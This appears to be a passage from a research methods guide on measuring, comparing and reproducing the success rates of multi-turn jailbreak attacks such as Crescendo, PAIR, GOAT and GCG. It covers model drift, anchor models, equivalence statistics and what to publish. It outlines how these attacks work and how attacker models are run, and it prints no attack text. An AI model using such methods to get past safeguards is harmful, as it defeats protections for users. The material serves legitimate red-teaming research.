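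The name of an attack does not identify its attacker model either. Three papers report results for Crescendo, each with a different attacker model. The original used GPT-4. Pavlova and colleagues kept its prompts and retry rules but used their own unnamed model when they compared Crescendo with GOAT, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Evidence that hosted models drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Because these were separate versions, the results show that behavior can change when an alias moves to a new version, but not that a single snapshot changes.

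In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested GPT models with GCG attack strings they had developed against Vicuna, an open model. In the main results, the strings succeeded on 47% of 100 goals against GPT-3.5 and 4% against GPT-4. An appendix reports that after the team released the prompts, the rate on GPT models fell to about 5% in a test dated 5 June 2024, probably because of safety patches.

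GPT-4's rate was already that low, so the fall must have come from GPT-3.5, and a drop of 42 points on 100 goals is far too large to be chance. The benchmark's GPT targets were dated versions. Chao and colleagues do not state whether the later test used the same versions. If it did, something changed while the version name stayed the same, and the most likely explanation is a new filter. OpenAI has since shut down the GPT-4 version and scheduled the GPT-3.5 version for shutdown in September 2026, so repeating the test can no longer settle the question.

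The fall is also weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 resisted other attacks. The team had shared its prompts with leading AI companies before publication, and a provider can block known strings without making a model safer in general. Another attack in the benchmark, which combines a hand-written template with a random search, reached 93% on GPT-3.5.

In the same appendix, Chao and colleagues compare hosted and local copies of the same open weights. When they ran Vicuna and Llama Guard through the hosting company Together AI, attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3 points from those on their own machines, or one to three verdicts on 100 goals. They accept results from either source but prefer local ones, and they record the date and type of hosting for each leaderboard entry. The gap could be larger for an attacker agent, because small differences build up over a conversation.

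GPT and Vicuna were targets in these results, and Llama Guard was a classifier inside defences, so none of the results measures an attacker. Attackers run on the same services, so the same mechanisms apply to them, but the size of the effect could be quite different. For example, a patch that blocks a published string might not affect an attacker that writes new messages each time, while a filter that reacts to the attacker's instructions could stop it completely.

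### Using anchor models to locate a change

An anchor model has stored weights and fixed settings, and the tester runs it again at intervals to see whether another part of the set-up has changed. Anchors can play either side of the conversation:

| Regular check | What a change in the success rate suggests |
|---|---|
| Hosted attacker against an anchor target | The attacker has changed |
| Anchor attacker against a hosted target | The target or its filters have changed |
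| Anchor attacker against an anchor target | The control code, serving software or hardware has changed |
| Judge on a fixed set of stored transcripts | The judge has changed |

Suppose a hosted attacker's success rate against a hosted target falls from 50% to 35% between March and June. If the attacker's success rate against the anchor target also falls, the attacker has probably become weaker. If that rate holds steady but the anchor attacker does worse against the hosted target, the target has probably become more resistant. If both the attacker and the target have changed, both checks will show a change. The first three checks need a judge that stays the same, preferably an open one.

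The anchor target has to be one that the attacker beats only some of the time. In *JailbreakBench*, PAIR succeeded on 69% of goals against Vicuna and none against Llama 2. Llama 2 would be a poor anchor for PAIR, because a weaker attacker would still score 0% and a slightly stronger one might too. A target that the attacker beats nearly every time would also hide an improvement. Two or three anchors with different levels of resistance are safer than one.

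A steady rate on an anchor doesn't prove that the attacker is unchanged. The test may be too small to detect a change, so the tester should use the power formulas given earlier to choose the number of conversations. An update might also change results only on harder targets, for example by making the attacker better at recovering from refusals that an old anchor rarely gives.

Monthly checks with a 5% significance threshold have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Repeating any check that shows a change before acting on it removes most of these false alarms.

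### Snapshots, stored weights and side-by-side running

| Remedy | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot with every setting specified | Prevents changes from moved aliases and new defaults | Almost free, but filters can still change and the snapshot will eventually retire |
| Open attacker with stored weights and serving software | Prevents all five kinds of change | Needs suitable hardware, and the attacker gradually falls behind newer models |
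| Anchor models | Show which part of the set-up changed | Need extra conversations at every check and cannot undo a change |
| Old and new attackers side by side | Shows how the two differ on the same targets | Roughly doubles the number of conversations and must happen before the shutdown |

To preserve an open attacker, the tester needs to keep the weights, the files that convert text into tokens, the template that marks who is speaking, the exact serving software, and a record of the numerical precision. A 32-billion-parameter model such as Qwen-2.5-32B takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage is cheap compared with the hardware that runs it. If a hosting company serves the open model, some of the risks of a hosted attacker return, because the company can change its software or stop offering the model.

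OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching. For an attacker, that means alternating between the two models on the same goals, with the same judge, and against every target that matters as well as the anchors. Results from the anchors alone will not show how the new attacker compares with the old one on other targets.

Sixty days is enough to run such a comparison but leaves little time to design it, so testers do better to choose the successor, the goals and the number of conversations when the first series starts. A preview model could disappear at two weeks' notice, so a tester who adopts one should run a second attacker alongside it from the beginning.

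Replacing a judge that is about to be retired takes much less work, because the old and new judges can both score the stored transcripts without any new conversations. This isn't enough when the judge guides the attack, as in TAP, because changing the judge can then change the conversations themselves.

### Why a 12-point correction is unsafe

Suppose an old attacker succeeds in 45% of conversations with the anchor target, and its replacement succeeds in 57% with the same goals, budget and judge. The provider then shuts down the old attacker, and the new one scores 40% against a new target. Subtracting the 12-point difference gives an estimate of 28% for the old attacker, which would allow comparison with its scores against earlier targets.

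The trouble is that 12 points is the difference between two attackers against one target. On another target the difference depends on why the new attacker is better:

| Source of the new attacker's advantage | Advantage on the new target | What the old attacker would have scored |
|---|---|---|
| A technique that the new target resists | 0 points | 40% |
| A technique that works equally well on both targets | 12 points | 28% |
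| Better recovery from refusals, which the new target gives more often | 30 points | 10% |

The anchor results fit all three rows equally well.

Real differences between attackers vary this much. Zhang and colleagues built CrescendoX, an attack that combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying. They ran it and ordinary Crescendo on 21 targets with the same attacker model, budget and judge. CrescendoX scored 13.6 points higher on GPT-5, close to the difference in the invented example. In the last column below, GPT-5 is the anchor, and Crescendo's predicted score is CrescendoX's score minus 13.6 points.

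| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | Difference | Crescendo as predicted from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | +37.1 | 51.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | +31.4 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | +5.7 | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | +0.6 | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | −6.3 | 11.0% |

The prediction is 24 points too high for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 20 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 159 goals per target, each difference has a margin of error of at most 11 points either way, so chance can't account for the gap between +37 and −6. The figures show that results on one target can be a very poor guide to results on another. They don't show how uneven the effect of a model update would be, because these two attackers share one model and differ in their control code.

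Subtraction can also give impossible values at low rates. If the new attacker scored 8% on a very resistant target, the corrected rate would be −4%. Using odds avoids this. The odds of success on the anchor are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, for the old attacker and 0.57/0.43, or 1.33, for the new one. The ratio between them is 1.62. Dividing the new target's odds by 1.62 turns 40% into 29% and 8% into 5%. But this still assumes that the ratio is the same on every target, which is the assumption that failed in the table.

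Even the 12-point difference may be partly due to chance. If each anchor rate comes from 100 independent conversations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +26 points. If the new target's 40% also comes from 100 conversations, the corrected rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 17 points, compared with 10 for the uncorrected 40%.

The safest course is to report 40% with the new attacker, mark a break in the series, and compare the new target only with others that the new attacker has tested. If the old attacker is still available, running it on the new target is much better than any correction. If both attackers have run on, say, eight varied targets and the difference was always between 9 and 14 points, a rough conversion for a similar ninth target would be reasonable, as long as the margin of error included the variation between targets. No conversion would be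 useful with differences like those for CrescendoX.

### Open attackers or the strongest hosted one

A tester who uses an open-weight attacker can run the same model five years later, and so can anyone who doubts the result. There is also no filter between the attacker and the control code. Open-weight attackers are therefore the better choice for tracking targets over time or comparing two versions of one target.

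The main objection to an open attacker is that it may be too weak to show what a determined person could achieve today. Pavlova and colleagues found that GOAT's success depended largely on the attacker model, which has to follow long instructions and reason well. Some models replied to the attack strategy instead of carrying it out. *JailbreakBench* shows how misleading a weak attack can be. PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2, but the random-search attack succeeded on 90% of the goals.

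But the most capable hosted model may refuse to write attacks or sit behind a filter, and then it can do worse than a less capable model that cooperates. Pavlova and colleagues preferred a model with little or no safety training for that reason. People with harmful aims can also use open models, including ones with their safety training removed, so an open attacker may represent part of the present risk quite well. In the *MT-JailBench* tests, Qwen-2.5-32B, released in 2024, still reached 81% on Grok 4.1 Fast and 64% on Gemini 3 Pro. It reached only 25% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same attack, and that figure can't show whether a stronger attacker would do much better.

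A fixed open attacker can also become less useful as a test over time, because developers can train their models on its attacks. Pavlova and colleagues suggest training on conversations from GOAT as a defence. The attacker's success rate would then fall even if the target were no safer against other attackers. The drop in GCG's success on GPT-3.5 may be an extreme case, since the "attacker" there was a fixed list of published strings. Keeping some goals and attacker instructions private makes such training harder, but then outsiders can't repeat the full test.

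Reporting both kinds of attacker is usually worth the extra work for a major release. An entry might read: "Open attacker, unchanged since 2025: 22%. Strongest hosted attacker available to us in December 2026, with its snapshot: 41%." Readers can compare the 22% with earlier releases and use the 41% as a better guide to current risk. An average of the two would be useful for neither purpose. If the open attacker's success rate falls from one release to the next while the rate for the hosted attackers current at each release stays about the same, the target may have become more resistant to the old attacker in particular, or the newer attackers may have improved as fast as the target did. Running the current hosted attacker on the previous release too, if that release is still available, would help separate these explanations.

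If a developer can afford only one attacker, the choice depends on what the test is for. Checking whether last week's change weakened a model requires the open-weight attacker, while deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires the strongest attacker available, even if nobody can repeat the test a year later.

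## Repeating a published result

A second team can repeat a published attack test by rescoring the original transcripts, rebuilding the whole test, or doing something in between. Each kind of repeat checks a different part of the result.

### Four levels of repetition

| What the second team does | What a matching result supports | What stays untested | What the first team must share |
|---|---|---|---|
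| Judges the stored transcripts again | The original verdicts | Whether new conversations would go the same way | Transcripts |
| Replays the stored attacker messages to the target | Those messages still work on that target | Whether the attacker would write equally good ones again | Attacker messages |
| Runs the same attacker afresh | The published success rate | Whether the finding depends on that attacker | Code, instructions, model versions and settings |
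| Runs a different attacker on the same goals | A broader claim about the target | The published success rate | Goals and judge |

Judging the transcripts again is the cheapest. With the original judge, it finds recording errors and the judge noise described earlier. With a different judge, it shows how far the result depends on the definition of success. *GRAF* (2025) gives rates for two attacks on HarmBench, averaged over six targets, under two ways of judging:

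| Judge | Crescendo | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT model | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| A search for refusal phrases | 96.7% | 66.4% |

PAIR is the stronger attack when the GPT judge scores the replies, but Crescendo is stronger with the phrase search. The phrase search counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is unrelated to the goal.

A judge can also favour the attack it was written for. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges that came with two attacks, Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. The two judges usually gave similar success rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations the Chain of Attack judge found fewer than half as many successes as the Foot-in-the-Door judge. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports a similar mismatch between its automated scorer and its own definition of success, so the researchers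 carried out five attacks by hand for one part of the study.

Running a different attacker is the weakest check on the original figure. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten targets with one judge. Against GPT-5.1, TAP succeeded on none of the goals, while the strongest attack succeeded on 94%. A low rate from a second attacker therefore doesn't contradict a high rate from the first. But if several very different attackers all do better against one model than another, the difference is probably due to the models.

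### Why replay is weaker than it looks

Replay works reasonably well for attacks that send single messages, provided the second team replays all of them. Suppose half of an attacker's messages each have a 70% chance of success and the other half 10%, so that 40% succeed overall. If the second team replays only the messages that succeeded, about 63% will succeed again even though nothing has changed, because the first successes were partly luck. Anyone who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the target had improved.

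In a multi-turn test, the stored messages respond to replies that the target may not give again. A message may then refer to something the target did not say this time, or continue an approach that a live attacker would have changed.

Earlier turns can greatly affect whether the target complies. In the three-message example from Russinovich and colleagues, the second message had a 99.99% chance of compliance after the first exchange and 36.2% on its own. They also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time, and the chance of compliance with the last message generally rose as they added more of the reply. The target's own words were therefore part of what made the attack work, and replaying the attacker's messages doesn't control them. The attack can still work after some changes to a reply, because when they removed the most influential sentence, the remaining text still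 brought the chance close to 100%.

A replay also can't recover from a refusal as Crescendo does, by rewording the refused message and continuing. If a stored conversation has five messages and the target now refuses each one 10% of the time, all five get through in only 59% of replays.

A successful multi-turn replay is good evidence that the target is still vulnerable. A failed replay is weak evidence that the target has become safer, because the recorded attacker messages may not fit the target's new replies. Reusing the original conversation up to the last message avoids this mismatch, but it tests only the final step, and the target might no longer have written the earlier replies.

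### Does 48 in 100 agree with 60 in 100?

Suppose the first team reports 60 successes in 100 conversations and the second gets 48 in 100 with the same attacker. The difference is 12 percentage points, and if the conversations are independent its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}+\frac{0.48\times0.52}{100}} = 7.0 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −2 to +26 points, so the rates could be equal, or the second could be about 26 points lower. The repeat therefore doesn't closely confirm the first figure or show that the rate changed.

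Checking whether the new rate falls inside the original margin of error ignores the chance error in the second run. The Wilson interval for 60 in 100 is 50% to 69%, so a new rate of 48% would count as a failed repeat. Two equally large runs of exactly the same test would fail this check about one time in six.

Verdicts for each goal can settle what the totals leave open. Suppose both teams used the same 100 goals with one conversation each:

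| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded both times | 40 goals | 30 goals |
| Succeeded only the first time | 20 goals | 30 goals |
| Succeeded only the second time | 8 goals | 18 goals |
| Failed both times | 32 goals | 22 goals |
| 95% interval for the difference | +2 to +22 points | −1 to +25 points |

Both patterns give 60 and 48 successes. Pattern A shows a real fall in the success rate, but in Pattern B so many goals changed in both directions that the gap of 12 could easily be chance. A second team that has only the published percentage can't tell which pattern it has.

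### Showing that two rates agree

Finding no significant difference between two runs doesn't show that they agree, for the same reason that it doesn't show that two models are equally safe. To show agreement, the tester has to reverse the usual burden of proof: assume that the rates differ by at least some margin, and look for evidence that they don't. This is called an equivalence test. In practice, the tester calculates a 90% interval for the difference and claims agreement only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% error on each side.)

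| First run | Repeat | Difference shown? | Agreement within 5 points shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 48 of 100 | No | No |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,160 of 2,000 | No | Yes |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,800 of 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the rates almost certainly differ, but by less than 5 points. Whether that counts as a successful repeat depends on how the result will be used, so the second team should choose the margin before seeing the results. A margin of 5 points makes sense if a release decision depends on the exact rate. If the original claim was that one attack beats another by 30 points, a margin of 10 points is probably tight enough.

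If both true rates equal $p$ and the margin is $e$, the number of conversations in each run for an 80% chance of showing agreement is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

If both runs have a true rate of 60%, a margin of 5 points requires 1,645 conversations in each run. This rises to about 3,300 if the true rates differ by 2 points. A 10-point margin with equal rates requires 412.

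The size of the original test limits how precisely a second team can check its result. With 100 conversations, the first team's rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 90% interval for the difference between the two teams' rates extends at least 8 points either way, however large the repeat. A repeat can confirm the original rate to within 5 points only if the original test had at least 260 conversations.

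These numbers apply when each run draws a new random sample of goals. If both teams use the same list and the claim covers only that list, the within-goal variance replaces $p(1-p)$. If that variance is 0.15, as in the earlier example, the requirement falls to about 1,030 conversations per run, or roughly ten on each of 100 goals.

### What shared frameworks have achieved

Much of the difficulty in repeating an attack comes from settings the paper leaves out. A shared framework reduces this difficulty by running every attack on the same software. *MT-JailBench*, from Zhang and colleagues, splits each multi-turn attack into five modules: a judge, a strategy, a prompt generator, a method of rewriting failed prompts, and a flow controller, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Users can swap one module while keeping the rest, and can cap the number of turns, retries and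 exchanges with the target.

They ran Crescendo on the same 159 goals in three experiments, with the same attacker model and judge but different caps on exchanges per goal. This is close to a repeatability test, although they did not design it as one.

| Target | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 20 exchanges | Up to 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% |
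| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.0% |

The cap seems to make little difference to Crescendo, so each row is close to three runs of the same test. The widest spread is 5 points, about what chance would produce with 159 goals. X-Teaming's rate on GPT-5 depends heavily on the budget, as described earlier, so a second team that overlooked the cap could reproduce Crescendo's results but miss X-Teaming's by a wide margin.

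*MT-JailBench* compares attacks under equal conditions but does not compare its success rates with those in the original papers. Its versions of the attacks also differ from the originals. Its Crescendo has five turns instead of ten, and uses one judge with a five-point scale instead of separate judges for success and refusal. Zhang and colleagues also removed one of Foot-in-the-Door's two ways of repairing a failed prompt, to make the attacks' parts interchangeable in one set of experiments.

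*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, focuses on software faults. It includes 12 attacks, including PAIR and Crescendo, and runs them on open models. A companion package provides 13 judges and warns the user when a setting differs from the published one.

One fault was in how earlier tools checked token sequences. Some attacks, such as GCG, search directly for a sequence of tokens, but a real user can only type text. When software converts that text back into tokens, characters on either side of a token boundary can merge into a different token, so some sequences that work in the search are impossible to type. Earlier tools checked only the added string, so they missed merges with the text around it. In 3,000 GCG runs, a new check that included the surrounding text caught an extra 2% of candidate sequences, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of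 them. Together with other corrections to how the software prepares text, this raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B by up to 28%, with the same model, goals and attack. When a second team repeats an attack, a bug in its software can therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the target.

Common routines for generating replies in batches also mishandled the padding that software often adds to shorter prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, only 19% of batched replies matched the reply to the same prompt processed alone. With the corrected routine, 71% matched. *AdversariaLLM* warns that results may still vary slightly between machines, partly because of the batch-size effects described earlier.

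The toolbox also stores every token that the model receives, including hidden ones from the chat template. Some templates insert the current date, so replaying the same messages a week later is a slightly different test, and the stored tokens show the difference.

### Independent reruns of PAIR, Crescendo and GOAT

Fang and colleagues ran the largest set of reruns. Their system uses language models to read a paper, write the attack code and check the code against the paper. They then ran each attack with settings as close as possible to those used for one result in the original paper. Across 30 attacks, the rerun rate averaged 0.26 points above the published rate.

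The individual differences behind that average range from −16 to +20 points. By the rates in their table, 18 of the 30 repeats came within 5 points of the original and six missed by more than 10. The procedure also raised the average, because the system looked for errors and tried again when a repeat fell more than 10 points short, but did nothing similar when a repeat scored too high. Without those second attempts, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below zero.

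Their set includes PAIR and TAP but not Crescendo or GOAT. Other figures for Crescendo and GOAT come from papers that used them as baselines for a new attack, such as *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), which lists both. The table shows the original figures beside the later ones.

| Attack and source | Target | Goals | Attacker model | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, original as listed by Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | Not listed | GPT-4 | 62% |
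| PAIR, Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | Matched to the paper | GPT-4 | 64% |
| PAIR, Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40%, or 76% in ten attempts |
| Crescendo, original | GPT-4 | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56%, or 98% in ten attempts |
| Crescendo, Zhou and Arel | GPT-4 | JailbreakBench | Mixtral | GPT-4 | 32%, or 71% in ten attempts |
| Crescendo, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 159 from HarmBench | Qwen-2.5-32B | GPT-4o | 74% to 79% |
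| GOAT, original | GPT-4 Turbo | JailbreakBench | Unnamed | Llama 3 70B | 88% in ten attempts |
| GOAT, Zhou and Arel | GPT-4 | JailbreakBench | Mixtral | GPT-4 | 47%, or 88% in ten attempts |

PAIR's 62% and 64% look like a close match. The 62% used a GPT-4 judge, so it probably comes from an earlier version of the paper than the one with Llama Guard. Both rates are multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from 50 goals, with a difference of one success. At that sample size, the 95% interval for the difference is about 19 points either way, so the match is reassuring but far from precise. TAP fell from 94% to 86% in the same reruns, which could also be chance with 50 goals.

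Russinovich and colleagues got only 40% for PAIR on the same target. They ran the published code but replaced the attacker model with GPT-4, used their own judge, and picked one of the top-scoring prompts at random in each attempt. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate. For example, GPT-4 may have been reluctant to write attacks.

None of the later Crescendo figures comes from a repeat of the original experiment, because the goals, attacker model and turn limit all changed. The lower turn limit alone could explain the fall from 98% to 71%. Zhou and Arel allowed five turns, half the original number, and Pavlova and colleagues found that Crescendo needs more turns than GOAT to reach its peak.

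GOAT's rate is 88% in both rows despite the different attacker model and judge, but Zhou and Arel's figure may not be a new measurement. JailbreakBench has 100 goals, so one or ten attempts per goal should give whole percentages. Zhou and Arel's baseline rates for Llama 3.1 70B, which Pavlova and colleagues did not test, are all whole numbers, but seven of their eight baseline rates for GPT models have decimals, including 87.9% for GOAT. They most likely took the GPT rates from earlier work, although they mark borrowed figures in another table and not in this one. GOAT's published rate has no clear independent confirmation until someone reruns the attack on a target from the original paper.

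### What to publish

| Item | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Full instructions for the attacker and the judge | Small changes in wording can change the attack or the definition of success |
| Code, including retries and error handling | Papers rarely describe every default |
| Exact model versions and the dates of the runs | The provider may have changed or retired a model since |
| Sampling settings and all limits | Different settings or limits can change the success rate |
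| One row per conversation, with goal, repeat number, verdict and reason for ending | Totals do not allow a paired comparison |
| Transcripts | Nobody can judge or replay conversations they don't have |

Having the original code helps most clearly with complicated attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For GTA, a multi-turn attack based on game theory, the rate rose from about 51% to 100%, which matches the published figure. For the other four, the version built without the code came closer to the published rate, because the version built with it exceeded that rate. Fang and colleagues chose some of these attacks because they had exceeded their published rates by a wide margin, so the comparison exaggerates this effect. Code seems to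 matter most for preventing a large failure, but it doesn't guarantee a close match.

Russinovich and colleagues had to reproduce many-shot jailbreaking without code to compare it with Crescendo. The attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful compliance, which the original team had written with a private model. The public model that team suggested as a substitute produced no examples that worked, so Russinovich and colleagues took examples from another dataset. The prompt was then too long for their version of GPT-4, so they switched versions and cut the examples from 128 to 100. Because of these changes, their lower score for the attack is weak evidence about the original result.

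Papers can report success counts with no extra work. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) lists 162 successes out of 200 against one target, a rate of 81.0% with a Wilson interval of 75.0% to 85.8%, and gives the same figures for three other targets. A second team can use these counts to calculate an interval for the difference between its success rate and the published one, but it cannot pair the two sets of results by goal.

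### Transcripts that contain harmful text

A successful transcript contains a working attack and, often, the harmful text it produced. Pavlova and colleagues printed their attacker's instructions and one full conversation in an appendix. They argue that the method adds no danger beyond that of existing attacks and open models without safety training, and that developers need to see weaknesses to fix them. The conversations in the main text contain extremist and racist writing, which is offensive but gives no technical help. The argument would be much weaker for a transcript with instructions for making a weapon.

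Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both released their code while acknowledging that it could help attackers. Fang and colleagues' release is harder to justify because their system turns a paper into a running attack in 28 minutes on average. But their results also suggest that withholding code gives limited protection once a paper describes the method. They rebuilt eight of their 30 attacks from the text alone, and those eight still succeeded on 75% to 96% of goals.

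Publishing everything except the dangerous text is a reasonable compromise. The public files can hold the code, settings and one row per conversation, with a number in place of the goal if the goal's wording is itself a risk. Researchers who agree to conditions can get the transcripts on request. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the transcript files, a short code that changes if the files change, so that these researchers can confirm they have the original conversations.

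If even restricted sharing is too risky, the original team can ask an outside group to judge a random sample of transcripts on the team's own computers and publish how often the group agreed with the original verdicts. This checks the judging without releasing any text. Replacing only the harmful passages with a marker is of limited use, because those passages are usually what the judge has to assess.
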